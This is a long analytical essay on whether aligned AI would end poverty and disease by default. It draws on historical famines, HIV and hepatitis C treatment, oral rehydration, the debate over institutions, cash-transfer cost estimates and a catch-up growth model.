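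In the ideal case, where the copying never fails and the drive doesn't harm its carriers, the fraction of gene copies without the drive is squared each generation. If a release brings the drive to 1 percent of copies, the share without it falls from 99 percent to 98, then 96, and to under 1 percent after nine generations, which mosquitoes can get through in about a year. A real drive would spread more slowly, particularly one that makes females infertile, and the mosquitoes might evolve resistance. Several mosquito species carry malaria, so one drive might not be enough.

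Gene drives make delivery easier but consent harder to get. A parent can refuse a vaccine for one child without stopping the campaign, but nobody can opt out of a change to the local mosquitoes. Mosquitoes also fly across borders, so a government that objects may have good grounds for trying to stop the whole project. The method works only for diseases that animals carry, so it doesn't help with cancer or with complications in childbirth far from a hospital.

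Amodei takes much of this into account. He guesses that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He suggests aiming for poor countries to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today. That would be a huge improvement, but many people would still die if cures arrived slowly. At malaria's current toll, about 600,000 people would die for each year that a cure is late.

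People who cite his optimism tend to leave out his condition that reaching the goal will require "a huge effort in global health, philanthropy, political advocacy", with help from AI companies and governments. His forecast therefore depends on a great many people still working on global health after powerful AI arrives, and he does not predict that the cures will reach the poorest countries by default.

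## Did plentiful food and effective medicine end hunger and disease before?

Several times in the past two centuries, people have had enough food or a good enough treatment to end a problem long before it ended. In some cases the problem then shrank quickly, but in others people kept dying of it for decades. Some of the successes were as large as the failures, though critics of the claim that aligned AI would solve everything else usually cite the failures.

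### Bengal, 1943

Between two and three million people died in a famine in Bengal, then a province of British India, in 1943 and 1944. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the province had contained enough food for them. He calculated from official figures that the rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

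On Sen's theory, people starve when they lose the means to get food, whether or not the food exists. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) defines a person's *endowment* as everything they own, including their skills and ability to work. Their *entitlement* is the set of combinations of goods they could legally obtain with that endowment by growing things, trading, or claiming state benefits. If none of those combinations contains enough food to live on, they will starve unless they receive charity. A famine occurs when this happens to many people at once. A fisherman who buys rice with his earnings can starve if he loses his boat, if he catches too little, or if the price of fish falls too far relative to the price of rice.

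Sen found wage and price records from one Bengal district, Birbhum. In December 1941 an unskilled labourer there earned 0.37 rupees a day and a seer of rice, about two pounds, cost 0.14 rupees, so a day's wage bought a little over five pounds. By May 1943 the wage had risen to 0.50 rupees but the price had risen to 0.78, so a day's wage bought only 1.3 pounds. An adult needed at least a pound a day, so a labourer who could have fed five adults in 1941 could barely feed himself in 1943, and only on days when he found work.

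Prices rose so much partly because of the war. Military spending raised incomes in Calcutta, and the authorities and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers there, while rural wages lagged. In his 1985 lecture *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, Sen called this a "boom famine". People whose incomes stood still could afford less food because other people's rising incomes had pushed up prices. The same could happen in an economy that AI made much richer, unless AI also made food much more plentiful.

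Sen's harvest figures are open to serious doubt. The historian Mark Tauger objected in 2004 that they rest on forecasts rather than measurements. The difference matters because a fungus attacked the rice in 1942, and nobody realised how much damage it had done until after the harvest.

Colonial officials insisted in early 1943 that Bengal had plenty of rice and that hoarders were hiding it. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda tested this claim in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010). In August, 2,850 officers searched 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah over two days. He reports that they found about a month's food for the city, including what the government and employers held. The authorities brought 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, but only 43 involved rice. And if traders had been holding huge stocks, prices should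 have fallen further than they did after the next good harvest.

This is strong evidence that Bengal really was short of rice. One leading merchant estimated the shortfall at a million tons, in a province that needed about nine million a year. But the shortage was less severe in India as a whole. In June 1943 rice cost about five times as much in one Bengal market as in one in Sind, in western India. Neighbouring provinces were reluctant to send their grain elsewhere. Officials in Delhi had planned to send Bengal 370,000 tons of rice in the year from December 1942, but only 44,000 tons arrived in the first seven months.

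The remaining option was to bring food from overseas. Leo Amery, the minister for India in London, asked the war cabinet for ships, and in September the cabinet decided it could not spare them before the next harvest. Amery wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that starving "anyhow under-fed Bengalis" mattered less for the war than starving "sturdy Greeks". Ó Gráda concludes that the shortfall would have been manageable in peacetime and people died because those in charge put the war first.

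So Sen was probably wrong about the harvest, but the labourer's arithmetic is correct regardless, and defenders of the AI claim can draw a good argument from it. If rice had cost 0.19 rupees a seer in May 1943 instead of 0.78, a day's wage would have bought as much as it did in 1941. A technology that made food that cheap could have saved most of the victims without changing anybody's priorities.

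### Ireland, 1845 to 1850

About a million people died in Ireland after a disease destroyed much of the potato crop. Two-fifths of the population had eaten little else. Many people remember the famine for the ships that carried grain to England while the Irish starved. History Ireland's *Food Exports from Ireland 1846-47* describes historians' long dispute over how much those exports mattered. By the historian Austin Bourke's figures, Ireland imported roughly 900,000 tons of grain in 1847 and exported about 150,000. But it had exported more than it imported in 1846, and most of the imported grain arrived only after the terrible winter that followed. Keeping the exports at home would have saved lives that winter, but it could not have replaced the potatoes.

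Imported maize was of little use to a family with no money. The government first offered paid work on roads and similar projects, but *Ireland's Great Famine*, also by Ó Gráda, explains that this work often didn't reach the neediest, paid too little, and put hungry, badly clothed people outdoors in winter. The government then opened soup kitchens, which fed three million people a day at their peak in 1847, more than a third of the population. Deaths seem to have fallen while the kitchens were open.

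When food prices dropped that summer, the government decided the famine was now a local problem and left most of the relief to workhouses. People kept dying in large numbers for years. The economic historian Joel Mokyr pointed out that Britain spent under 10 million pounds on Irish relief and, a few years later, nearly 70 million on the Crimean War. Ireland had about a hundred members of Parliament, but hardly any of the starving could vote.

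A government without telephones or lorries fed a third of the country through the kitchens and then stopped, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that delivery was the main obstacle.

Cheap grain did eventually help Ireland. Brunt and Cannon (2004), in *The Irish grain trade from the Famine to the First World War*, found that imports of wheat and maize grew enormously and that wheat consumption per person tripled, mostly before 1875. This came a generation too late for the people who died in the Famine, and by then death and emigration had also left far fewer people to feed.

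### Hunger today

The world now produces far more food per person than in either of those periods. In 2023 the supply passed 3,000 kilocalories per person per day for the first time, according to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*. An average person needs roughly 2,300. Farmers also feed about 35 percent of all cereals to animals. Yet WHO's *UN report* (2026) estimates that 645 million people, or 7.8 percent of the world's population, went hungry in 2025. If each of them lacked 300 kilocalories a day, the missing food would be less than 1 percent of the world's supply.

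Growing more food would still help directly in Africa, where 309 million people, a fifth of the population, are hungry. The continent's food supply is only 2,556 kilocalories per person a day, so even a fairly equal division would leave many people without enough. Worldwide, the share of people who are hungry has fallen three years in a row, from 8.6 percent in 2022. But getting enough calories is a low standard. UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026) reports that nearly one person in three can't afford a healthy diet.

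### HIV drugs

In 1996 doctors began to treat HIV with three drugs at once, which kept the virus from multiplying. The death rate from AIDS in the United States fell by almost half within a year. But the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year, and patients had to take them for life. In 2002 about four million people in sub-Saharan Africa needed treatment, and the WHO estimated that about 50,000 were getting it.

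At 10,000 dollars each, drugs for those four million people would have cost 40 billion dollars a year, more than all the foreign aid the region received. The drugs cost far less than that to make. India at that time granted patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so Indian companies could legally copy it. In 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for 350 dollars per patient per year. At that price, treating the same four million people would cost 1.4 billion dollars a year.

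Activists fought both drug companies and the South African government over access to medicines. Thirty-nine drug companies sued South Africa over a law that made it easier to import cheaper medicines, and they dropped the case in 2001 after protests around the world. The country's president at the time doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back treatment even as it became affordable. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues later estimated that this led to more than 330,000 deaths. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group, took the government to court and won an order requiring it to provide a drug that protects newborns from HIV infection.

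Someone still had to pay for treatment, so governments set up the Global Fund in 2002 to pool money for fighting AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2003 the United States promised 15 billion dollars over five years through a new programme called PEPFAR. By 2024, 31.6 million of the roughly 41 million people with HIV were on treatment, and a year's supply of standard pills cost less than 50 dollars. Recent aid cuts threaten some of this progress.

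Many experts doubted that African patients would take complicated HIV pills on schedule. In 2006, Edward Mills and colleagues compared studies from sub-Saharan Africa and North America and found that 77 percent of the African patients took their drugs reliably enough, against 55 percent of the North American ones. What had looked like an obstacle in African society mostly disappeared once people could get the pills. People who think aligned superintelligence would solve such problems by default can reasonably ask how many of today's obstacles would disappear in the same way. But it took about twenty years after the first effective drug combinations for half of all people with HIV to get treatment, and millions died in that time.

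### A cure, and a packet of salts

In December 2013 the United States approved sofosbuvir for hepatitis C, an infection that slowly destroys the liver. Within a few years, combinations based on it were curing more than 95 percent of patients in about three months. This is close to the perfect drug people imagine AI inventing. A course cost 84,000 dollars in the United States at first, and generic versions now cost as little as 60 dollars in poorer countries. But of the about 50 million people infected in 2022, only about one in five had received treatment, according to the WHO.

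The main obstacle to curing hepatitis C is that most people who have it don't know, because they can carry the virus for decades without symptoms. Egypt had one of the highest infection rates in the world, largely because an earlier public health campaign had reused needles. Its government bargained the price of the cure down to 900 dollars a course, local companies then brought it below 100, and in 2018 and 2019 the government tested nearly 50 million people in seven months. It has treated more than four million. In the much richer United States, government researchers reported in 2023 that only about a third of those diagnosed over the previous decade had been cured. Insurers had refused to pay for many patients' treatment until their livers were badly damaged, and many other patients were in prison or had no regular doctor.

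A packet of oral rehydration salts costs a few cents, and parents can make a version at home, so price can't explain the failures of oral rehydration. Severe diarrhoea kills children by draining them of water and salt, and plain water doesn't replace these well. In the 1960s researchers found that sugar helps the gut absorb salt, and water follows the salt. During Bangladesh's war of independence in 1971, the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis ran out of intravenous fluid in a refugee camp and gave patients a mixture of sugar, salt and water to drink. The death rate fell from around 30 percent to under 4 percent.

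Oral rehydration salts have saved tens of millions of lives. Yet fewer than half of the world's children with diarrhoea get them, and more than 400,000 children under five still die of diarrhoea each year. Zachary Wagner and colleagues investigated why in a 2024 study of over 2,000 health providers in India. Actors posed as fathers of sick children, and some of the actors asked for the salts. The researchers also gave some providers free supplies. The providers' belief that parents didn't want the salts accounted for about 42 percent of the failures to prescribe them, while shortages accounted for only 6 percent.

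Oral rehydration salts don't stop the diarrhoea, so a parent sees no quick result and may prefer an antibiotic that does nothing. In the 1980s the Bangladeshi organisation BRAC dealt with this by sending women to teach some 12 million households how to mix salt, sugar and water. It paid the teachers according to how much the mothers remembered. Bangladesh now uses the treatment far more than most poor countries do.

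### Technologies that reached the poor

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural infection was in 1977, 181 years after Edward Jenner tested the first vaccine. For much of that time, the vaccine spoiled in the heat. By the 1960s, manufacturers could freeze-dry it, and a new forked needle used less vaccine per person and let people with little training give it.

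Biology also made smallpox easier to eradicate, because one vaccine dose protected people for years, no animal carried the virus, and the rash made cases easy to spot. But the disease was still killing about two million people a year when the WHO started its intensified campaign in 1967. Its workers learned to search for outbreaks and vaccinate everyone nearby, which took far fewer doses than vaccinating whole countries. The campaign lasted ten years and cost about $300 million.

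The Green Revolution depended on better seeds. Fertiliser gives wheat heavier heads, which make tall plants fall over, so Norman Borlaug and other plant breeders developed short varieties with stiff stems. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Douglas Gollin and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a ten-year delay in the new varieties of wheat, rice and other crops would have left average income in the developing world about 17 percent lower in 2010. For a labourer like the one in Birbhum, cheaper grain works like a rise in wages. But governments had to subsidise fertiliser and build irrigation. Africa also gained much less, partly because breeders put less work into crops such as cassava and millet.

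The fall in child mortality is probably the best evidence on the defenders' side. About one child in 11 died before age five in 1990, and about one in 27 does now. Much of this improvement reached countries that were still poor. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the increase in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and other measures that countries could adopt without first becoming rich.

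Mobile phones came closest to spreading by default. Sub-Saharan Africa had fewer than two subscriptions per hundred people in 2000 and about eighty two decades later, though some people have several. Phones spread without a charity campaign because companies could make money selling a few minutes of calls at a time to people with very little cash, and because a radio mast was far cheaper than a telephone line to every house. Governments still had to license the companies and let them compete.

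### Why some spread and others stalled

Writers tend to choose these cases because they are striking, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. But comparing them rules out some simple explanations. Oral rehydration salts are about the cheapest treatment there is, yet fewer than half of children with diarrhoea get them. HIV drugs are much harder to deliver, because patients need them every day for life, but they reach about three-quarters of the people who need them. That required a low price and a movement that frightened politicians and had two large funders behind it, and there has never been a similar movement for children with diarrhoea.

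Phones and seeds needed less outside help to spread because buyers could quickly see what they were getting and sellers could profit even from poor customers. A cure for a disease whose sufferers can't pay has neither advantage unless somebody else pays, as happened with HIV.

Political voice seems to matter most in emergencies. Sen argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because a free press and elections force leaders to act. Ó Gráda cites Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who found that Indian states gave more generous disaster relief where more people read newspapers and governments had more to fear from voters. In Bengal, wartime censors suppressed details of a devastating cyclone for months, and the people who controlled the ships did not answer to Bengali voters.

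None of these technologies could help with such problems. People still had to plan rice shipments, find the patients who needed a pill, and argue with insurers. A superintelligence could do all of this, so the failures of earlier technologies are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. It could tell every health worker in India that parents would accept the salts, repeating this until the workers believed it, and it could identify likely hepatitis C patients from their medical records.

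The analogy is stronger where the people in charge knew about the problem but cared more about something else. A superintelligence working for the war cabinet in 1943 would have predicted the bad harvest, and it might have made a better case for food than Amery did. Ó Gráda believes the authorities already knew about the shortfall, so the warning alone might have changed little. But the cabinet did offer 100,000 tons of barley from Iraq and up to 50,000 tons of wheat from Australia, which suggests it gave starving Bengalis some weight, though less than the war. The cabinet would probably have sent more grain if the AI had planned the convoys so well that ships were no longer scarce, but if it had freed only a few ships, they might well have carried munitions.

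## Are poor countries held back by missing knowledge or by politics?

The people who controlled the ships in 1943 cared more about the war than about Bengal. Some economists think countries stay poor for a similar reason, because the people in power benefit from the way things are. Others think poor countries mostly lack knowledge, good health or money. A superintelligence could teach people any skill they lacked, but it might only strengthen a government that keeps its people poor.

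### Advice for cotton mills

The best experiment on missing knowledge took place in cotton mills near Mumbai. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) asked whether bad management hurts firms or is a sensible response to low wages. Where labour is cheap, for example, mending faulty cloth might make more sense than preventing the faults.

Researchers recruited 17 family-owned firms, which had about 270 employees each and 28 plants in total. Consultants spent a month at each plant working out what was wrong. In 11 randomly chosen firms, they stayed four more months and helped managers introduce 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines regularly, recording every defect and keeping the floor tidy.

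In the final version of their study, Bloom and colleagues reported that productivity in those 11 firms' plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, while an earlier draft had put the gain at 11 percent. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, adds that defects fell by about half and annual profits rose by an estimated 325,000 dollars per plant. The consultants would normally have charged about 250,000 dollars, so the advice would have paid for itself within a year. Many managers had never heard of some of the practices, and others saw no need for them because their cloth was as good as that of other local firms.

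This is good evidence for the view that intelligence is the limiting factor. Mumbai mill owners lacked knowledge that factory managers in Osaka take for granted, and AI could supply it for almost nothing, even to a workshop with five employees. But the gain was small compared with the gap between countries. J-PAL puts Indian productivity at about 40 percent of the American level, and a 17 percent rise would bring that to about 47 percent.

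The consultants offered their advice free to 66 firms, but only 17 accepted. Firms that refused mostly said they didn't need help or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time. The researchers thought some might also have been wary of outsiders because their own taxes were not in order.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years later the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. They were still well ahead of the control plants, but few practices had spread to other firms. An AI manager would never resign or run out of time, but it would need an owner willing to give it access to the firm's accounts.

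### Institutions and dead settlers

In this debate, institutions are the rules that decide, for example, who can own land, start a business or take an official to court. Institutions are extractive if they let a small group take wealth from everyone else. A mill owner who expects the governor's cousin to seize any profitable mill has little reason to improve theirs, however good the advice they get.

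Rich countries have better institutions, but this is weak evidence that institutions made them rich, because rich countries can also afford better courts. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson looked for something that had shaped institutions long ago and affected incomes today only through them. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. They argued that where Europeans died quickly, few settled, and the colonial power set up a regime to extract what it could. Where Europeans survived, they settled and built institutions more like those at home. Both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule.

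To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that former colonies where many settlers died now score two points lower than those where few did on a scale of how safe property is from seizure, and have a quarter of the income. If settler deaths affect today's incomes only through institutions, those two points account for the whole fourfold difference, so each point doubles income. Using real data, the three economists estimated that institutions explain about three quarters of the income differences among former colonies. After accounting for institutions, they found that African countries and countries near the equator were no poorer than other former colonies.

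Albouy's comment on *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, published under the same title, disputed the study's data. The original study had given 36 of its 64 countries a death rate borrowed from another country, typically on mistaken or conflicting evidence. It also mixed labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign, who died at very different rates, in a way that favoured its hypothesis. After Albouy's corrections, the margin of error on the effect of institutions was often infinite. This can happen because the method divides the difference in income by the difference in institutions, so if the difference in institutions might be zero, the estimated effect could be any size.

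The three economists replied in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further* (2011). They agreed that a few extreme death rates might distort the result, but found that limiting the influence of those rates, if anything, strengthened it. They also objected that Albouy wanted to discard almost 60 percent of the sample, including all of Latin America, where good records exist. They won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, but the dispute continued. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, relayed the complaint that the data also fit many other theories.

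One of those theories is that settlers' knowledge made their colonies rich. Edward Glaeser and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that settlers brought schooling and skills as well as laws. If that theory is right, the same death rates are evidence that poor countries lack knowledge, and better mortality data would not settle which explanation is correct.

### The two Koreas

Korea comes closer to a clean test. Until 1945 it was one country under Japanese rule, with one language and culture, and the north had most of the heavy industry. The Bank of Korea now estimates that average income in the South is about thirty times that in the North. Nobody can measure the North's economy well, but even a much smaller gap would be too large for climate or inherited skills to explain.

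North Korea has engineers who can build nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and its leaders can easily find out how South Korea got rich. They probably avoid copying it because private firms and foreign visitors would make the country harder for them to control. A superintelligence aligned to those leaders could help them build better missiles and help the police keep better records on people.

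South Korea industrialised under military rulers, who steered bank loans to exporting firms, so the comparison with North Korea doesn't show that poor countries need democracy to grow. Most poor countries are far more open than North Korea, so politics probably explains less of their poverty than it does of North Korea's.

### Climate, disease and exports

Tropical countries have natural disadvantages. Rethink Priorities lists heat that slows workers, diseases that keep people from work and school, poor soils, and high transport costs for landlocked countries. Average income in the tropics was roughly 70 percent of that in temperate countries in 1820, but only 25 percent in 1992.

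Climate alone cannot explain why the income gap between tropical and temperate countries widened, because the climate changed far less than the gap did. A plausible reason is that plant breeders and medical researchers neglected tropical crops and diseases. If so, the tropics lack suitable technology, which AI could help invent. But Singapore is almost on the equator and is richer than most of Europe, and many regions that were rich in 1500 are poor today, although their soil and latitude are the same.

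Exports have been the most reliable way out of poverty. South Korea and Taiwan moved farmers into factories, sold cheap goods abroad and gradually learned to make more valuable ones. Rethink Priorities notes that factories in poor countries have tended to catch up with the world's best even where institutions were weak, although since 1990 this has mostly happened in small groups of formal firms. It fears that cheap automation in rich countries will remove the reason to buy from low-wage factories. AI could also replace jobs in call centres and basic programming, which some economists had hoped would take the place of factory work.

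### Governments that only look capable

Even a well-meaning government needs state capacity, the ability to raise taxes, enforce rules and deliver services. Many governments have the outward form of a capable state but can't do these things well. Researchers call this *isomorphic mimicry*, after harmless snakes that have the colours of venomous ones. In 2009 Global Integrity gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws 99 points out of 100, but a far lower score for how officials applied them. AI would make this imitation easier. A ministry that prosecutes nobody for corruption could still use AI to produce an excellent anti-corruption strategy and a website to track progress.

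Two experiments in India show when better technology helps a government and when it doesn't. In 2008, Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster described an attempt to stop nurses in Rajasthan from skipping work. The nurses had to stamp the time on a card, and the health administration promised to cut the pay of those who were absent too often. Attendance rose sharply at first, but within 16 months the effect had vanished, because local officials excused more and more absences even though they now knew who was missing.

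The state government of Andhra Pradesh introduced payment cards that checked welfare recipients' fingerprints. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar reported in 2016 that, in an experiment covering about 19 million people, recipients got their money faster and officials stole less of it. The state's leaders had strongly backed the cards, so better information seems to have helped where powerful people wanted to use it.

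### Rulers who need their people less

Rethink Priorities argues that AI could make bad governments worse. Rulers have often tolerated schools, public services and some rights because they needed productive workers. If machines do the work, rulers have less reason to tolerate them. AI also makes surveillance cheaper, so a government can stop a protest before it starts. AI hardware requires minerals that often come from badly governed countries, such as cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a ruler who controls a mine depends less on taxpayers. Rare-earth mining boomed in Myanmar after the 2021 coup and helped fund the military regime.

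A constraint is *binding* if people have to relax it before anything else will help. A farmer with plenty of seed and no water gains nothing from more seed. Rethink Priorities' main conclusion is that AI will most clearly ease the burdens of disease and climate, but that in many countries institutions and the lack of export industries are more likely to be binding. This is consistent with a malaria vaccine being good for people who stayed poor. Similarly, mobile money in East Africa reduced poverty and helped families through bad months, but there is much weaker evidence that it made the economy more productive.

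The report argues from existing research and does not measure AI's effect on any country's growth. It also says that it does not focus on superintelligence. More capable AI would ease some of its worries. For example, a country that lacks trained staff might not need them if AI and robots could do their jobs. But the worry about rulers would grow, because current AI can replace some clerks, while a superintelligence with robots could replace the whole workforce and the army.

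Oil states give some idea of what might follow, because their rulers already live off oil rather than their people's work. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and secure government jobs. Equatorial Guinea also became oil-rich by African standards, but many of its people are still poor, and the same president has ruled since 1979. Rulers who don't need their people may still be generous to them, but if they aren't, the people can do little about it.

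### Could cash get round the problem?

People could end extreme poverty by sending money, without agreeing on what causes it. The December 2025 version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, by Sahoo, Blumenstock, Niehaus, Selker and Wager, estimates the cost at 170 billion dollars a year for 23 countries. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, as Levitt (2026) notes in *What a Moonshot to End Extreme Poverty Would Cost*, so he has a stake in cash payments.

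Governments can't tell exactly who is poor, because a national survey typically covers only one to ten people in every 100,000. Officials can, however, see what a household's roof is made of, how many children live there and whether it has a refrigerator. The researchers used surveys to train neural networks that estimate how much consumption varies among households that look alike. They then looked for the payments that would most reduce the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line.

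Let *c* be the poverty line, and let *q*(*x*) be the level of consumption that all but a small fraction *a* of households with visible traits *x* exceed. The best policy pays each of these households *c* − *q*(*x*), or nothing if that is negative. The same fraction *a* then stays below the line in every group that gets money, so moving a dollar between groups wouldn't reduce the gap any further.

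Suppose three households look identical but live on 1.35, 1.95 and 2.55 dollars per person a day, and the poverty line is 2.15. The first lacks 80 cents and the second 20, so the gap is one dollar. An official who can't tell the households apart has to pay each of them 80 cents, or 2.40 in total, which is 2.4 times the gap. Suppose seven other households in the village own cars, so the official can safely leave them out. A universal income of 2.15 for all ten would cost 21.50, so the targeted payments cost 11 percent as much.

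In the 23 countries, the payments cost 5.5 times the reduction in the poverty gap and 19 percent of the cost of a universal income at the poverty line. The September 2026 version of *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* covers 34 countries with 76 percent of the world's extreme poor. Cutting the poverty rate in these countries from 13 to 1 percent would cost 211 billion dollars a year, which is 4.0 times the reduction in the gap and again 19 percent of the cost of a universal income. The ratio of cost to gap reduction ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 across countries, and tends to be highest where few people are poor and officials struggle to find them.

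AI can already help a little with finding poor people. In Togo, researchers tried setting payments from satellite images alone. This cost 18 percent more than using household surveys, but 24 percent less than paying everyone the same amount.

These figures use the World Bank's older poverty line of $2.15 a day. At the current line of $3, the cost in the 34 countries rises by 64 percent, to $347 billion. If the worldwide cost rose in the same proportion, it would be about 0.46 percent of world output rather than 0.28 percent.

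The calculation also leaves out a good deal. The payments would have to continue every year, and households move in and out of poverty, so officials would need to keep collecting data. In the average country studied, the payments would come to 16 percent of national output, more than twice what the country now gets in aid. That much foreign money could push up the exchange rate and hurt exporters, but it could also help local businesses. In an earlier experiment in rural Kenya, each dollar of cash expanded the village economy by about 2.50 dollars. Registering households and sending payments seems to cost little. But the researchers estimate only what is technically feasible, and they assume that the money comes on top of existing help. If a government cut its own spending on the poor by the same amount, it would undo much of the benefit.

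Much extreme poverty exists in countries whose better-off citizens could afford to end it. *Shortfall of Domestic Resources to Eradicate Extreme Poverty by 2030* (2024) describes a 2016 study by Hoy and Sumner, which estimated that about half of the world's extreme poverty would end if each developing country taxed income above 10 dollars a day at 50 percent and gave the proceeds to its poor. Adding the money that governments spend on fossil-fuel subsidies and their armies would raise the share to 77 percent. However, few governments could collect such a tax, and the poorest countries could not raise enough even if they did.

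Rich countries could pay for the rest. They gave aid worth 0.21 percent of world output in 2023, and have cut it sharply since. Yet in a 2026 survey of nine rich countries, 73.5 percent of respondents said they would support giving poor countries 0.5 percent of national output. Either politicians underestimate how much aid voters would support, or people tell pollsters they support more aid than they would be willing to fund through taxes.

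### Would more intelligent government help?

Amodei replies that intelligence also helps people govern well. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late twentieth century, and he credits planners who adopted a few key policies, such as promoting exports and refusing to rely on natural resources. He thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could plausibly do as well or better. The Indian experiments support his view in cases where owners or officials wanted to improve.

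But Amodei warns that corruption and poverty reinforce each other, and that some governments will distrust an AI's advice. He expects AI to improve health but sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy in the same way, because it helps autocrats with propaganda and surveillance. He hopes that AI could also coach dissidents and reformers, if dictators can't block it.

Intelligence can sometimes solve political problems too. In the 1980s China still required farmers and factories to deliver their planned quotas at the old prices, but let them sell anything they produced beyond that at market prices. Officials and customers who depended on the plan lost nothing, so they had little reason to resist. The economists Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland later called this "reform without losers". A superintelligence could probably invent many such bargains, including some that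 would buy off a corrupt customs service.

China's leaders expected growth to strengthen their hold on the country, but a ruler who expects growth to end his rule is much harder to persuade to allow it. Reformers could promise him a comfortable retirement, but as Acemoglu argued in 2003, he has no way to make them keep the promise once he has given up power. An AI that both sides trusted might be able to enforce the deal, but the ruler would first have to give it power over himself.

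## Would the new wealth reach poor countries and people who own nothing?

Even a government that wants its people to become richer may have to wait a long time for AI to help. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. At that pace, average income would rise sixfold in ten years. He adds that this is "not what happens by default".

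Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models what might happen instead. Its author, Rafael Latham-Proença, argues that AI will speed up growth in rich countries first, and that poor countries will fall much further behind before they benefit. Something similar happened after the Industrial Revolution. Average income in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's now. Latham-Proença makes grants to help poor countries catch up for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, so he has an interest in concluding that catching up matters enormously. But he has published his formulas and a calculator, so anyone can change his assumptions.

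### How a delay becomes a gap

In the model, an economy consists of a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes, and either people or machines do each one. Let *f* be the fraction of tasks that machines do, *K* the stock of machines and other capital, and *L* the amount of labour. Output is then

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

The formula divides *K* by *f* and *L* by 1 − *f* because the economy spreads its capital evenly over the machines' tasks and its labour evenly over the rest. Because of the exponents, output depends more on capital as machines take over more tasks. Doubling the capital raises output by 32 percent if machines do 40 percent of the tasks, by 87 percent if they do 90 percent, and by 100 percent if they do them all. Once machines do every task, a shortage of workers no longer holds growth back, because machines can keep building more machines.

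Automation starts slowly, speeds up, and slows down again when only the hardest tasks remain. Latham-Proença assumes that rich countries take 15 years to automate everything, and that their annual growth rises from 2 percent to 18 percent over that time.

The 18 percent comes from simulations in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), as the technical note *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) explains. In those simulations, a fully automated economy ends up growing at (*A* − *ρ* − *δ*)/*η* a year. Korinek and Suh set *A*, the yearly output from each dollar of capital, at 0.5; *ρ*, people's impatience to consume, at 0.04; *δ*, the share of capital that wears out each year, at 0.1; and *η*, how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, at 2. The result is 0.36/2, or 18 percent. Nobody has measured these values in an automated economy,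 so 18 percent is an assumption rather than a forecast. Shortages of energy or materials could make growth much slower, and AI that speeds up research could make it faster.

Poor countries follow the same curve, but *D* years later. Latham-Proença gives four reasons for the delay. More of their output comes from farming, mining and other physical work, which AI will probably automate later than office work. They have less money for machines and pay higher interest when they borrow, and an investment boom in rich countries could draw capital away from them. They often lack reliable electricity, good internet connections and managers who can reorganise a firm. Finally, their low wages give employers less reason to automate. If a robot that replaces one worker costs 50,000 dollars a year, an employer in Seattle who pays that worker 65,000 dollars would save 15,000, but one in Lilongwe, Malawi,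 who pays 2,000 would lose 48,000.

One formula covers all of these reasons except the mix of physical and office work. If machine costs halve every *h* years, and machines cost *r* times as much relative to labour in the poor country as in the rich one, the delay is *D* = *h* × log₂ *r*. If *r* is 10 and costs halve every three years, the delay is 3 × 3.3, or about ten years. Using differences in pay alone would overstate *r*, because an accountant in Malawi earns far less than one in Seattle but also completes less work.

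The same delay creates a larger income gap between countries when growth is faster. If one country is ten years behind another and both grow at 2 percent a year, the leader is 1.2 times as rich. If both grow at 18 percent, the leader is 5.2 times as rich.

Latham-Proença's main result compares incomes in low- and middle-income countries outside China, home to 5.4 billion people, with what they would be without the delay. Incomes without the delay end up e^(*BD*) times as high, where *B* is AI's boost to yearly growth and *D* is the delay in years. A boost of 16 percentage points and a delay of ten years give e^1.6, or about 5. The gap reaches this size after 25 years, by which time these countries have lost income worth about $1.2 quadrillion today, more than ten years of current world output. By Coefficient Giving's usual method of comparing income with lives, shortening the delay by a year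 would do as much good as saving 115 million lives. That figure depends heavily on how much improving a richer person's life is worth compared with saving someone else's, which economics can't settle.

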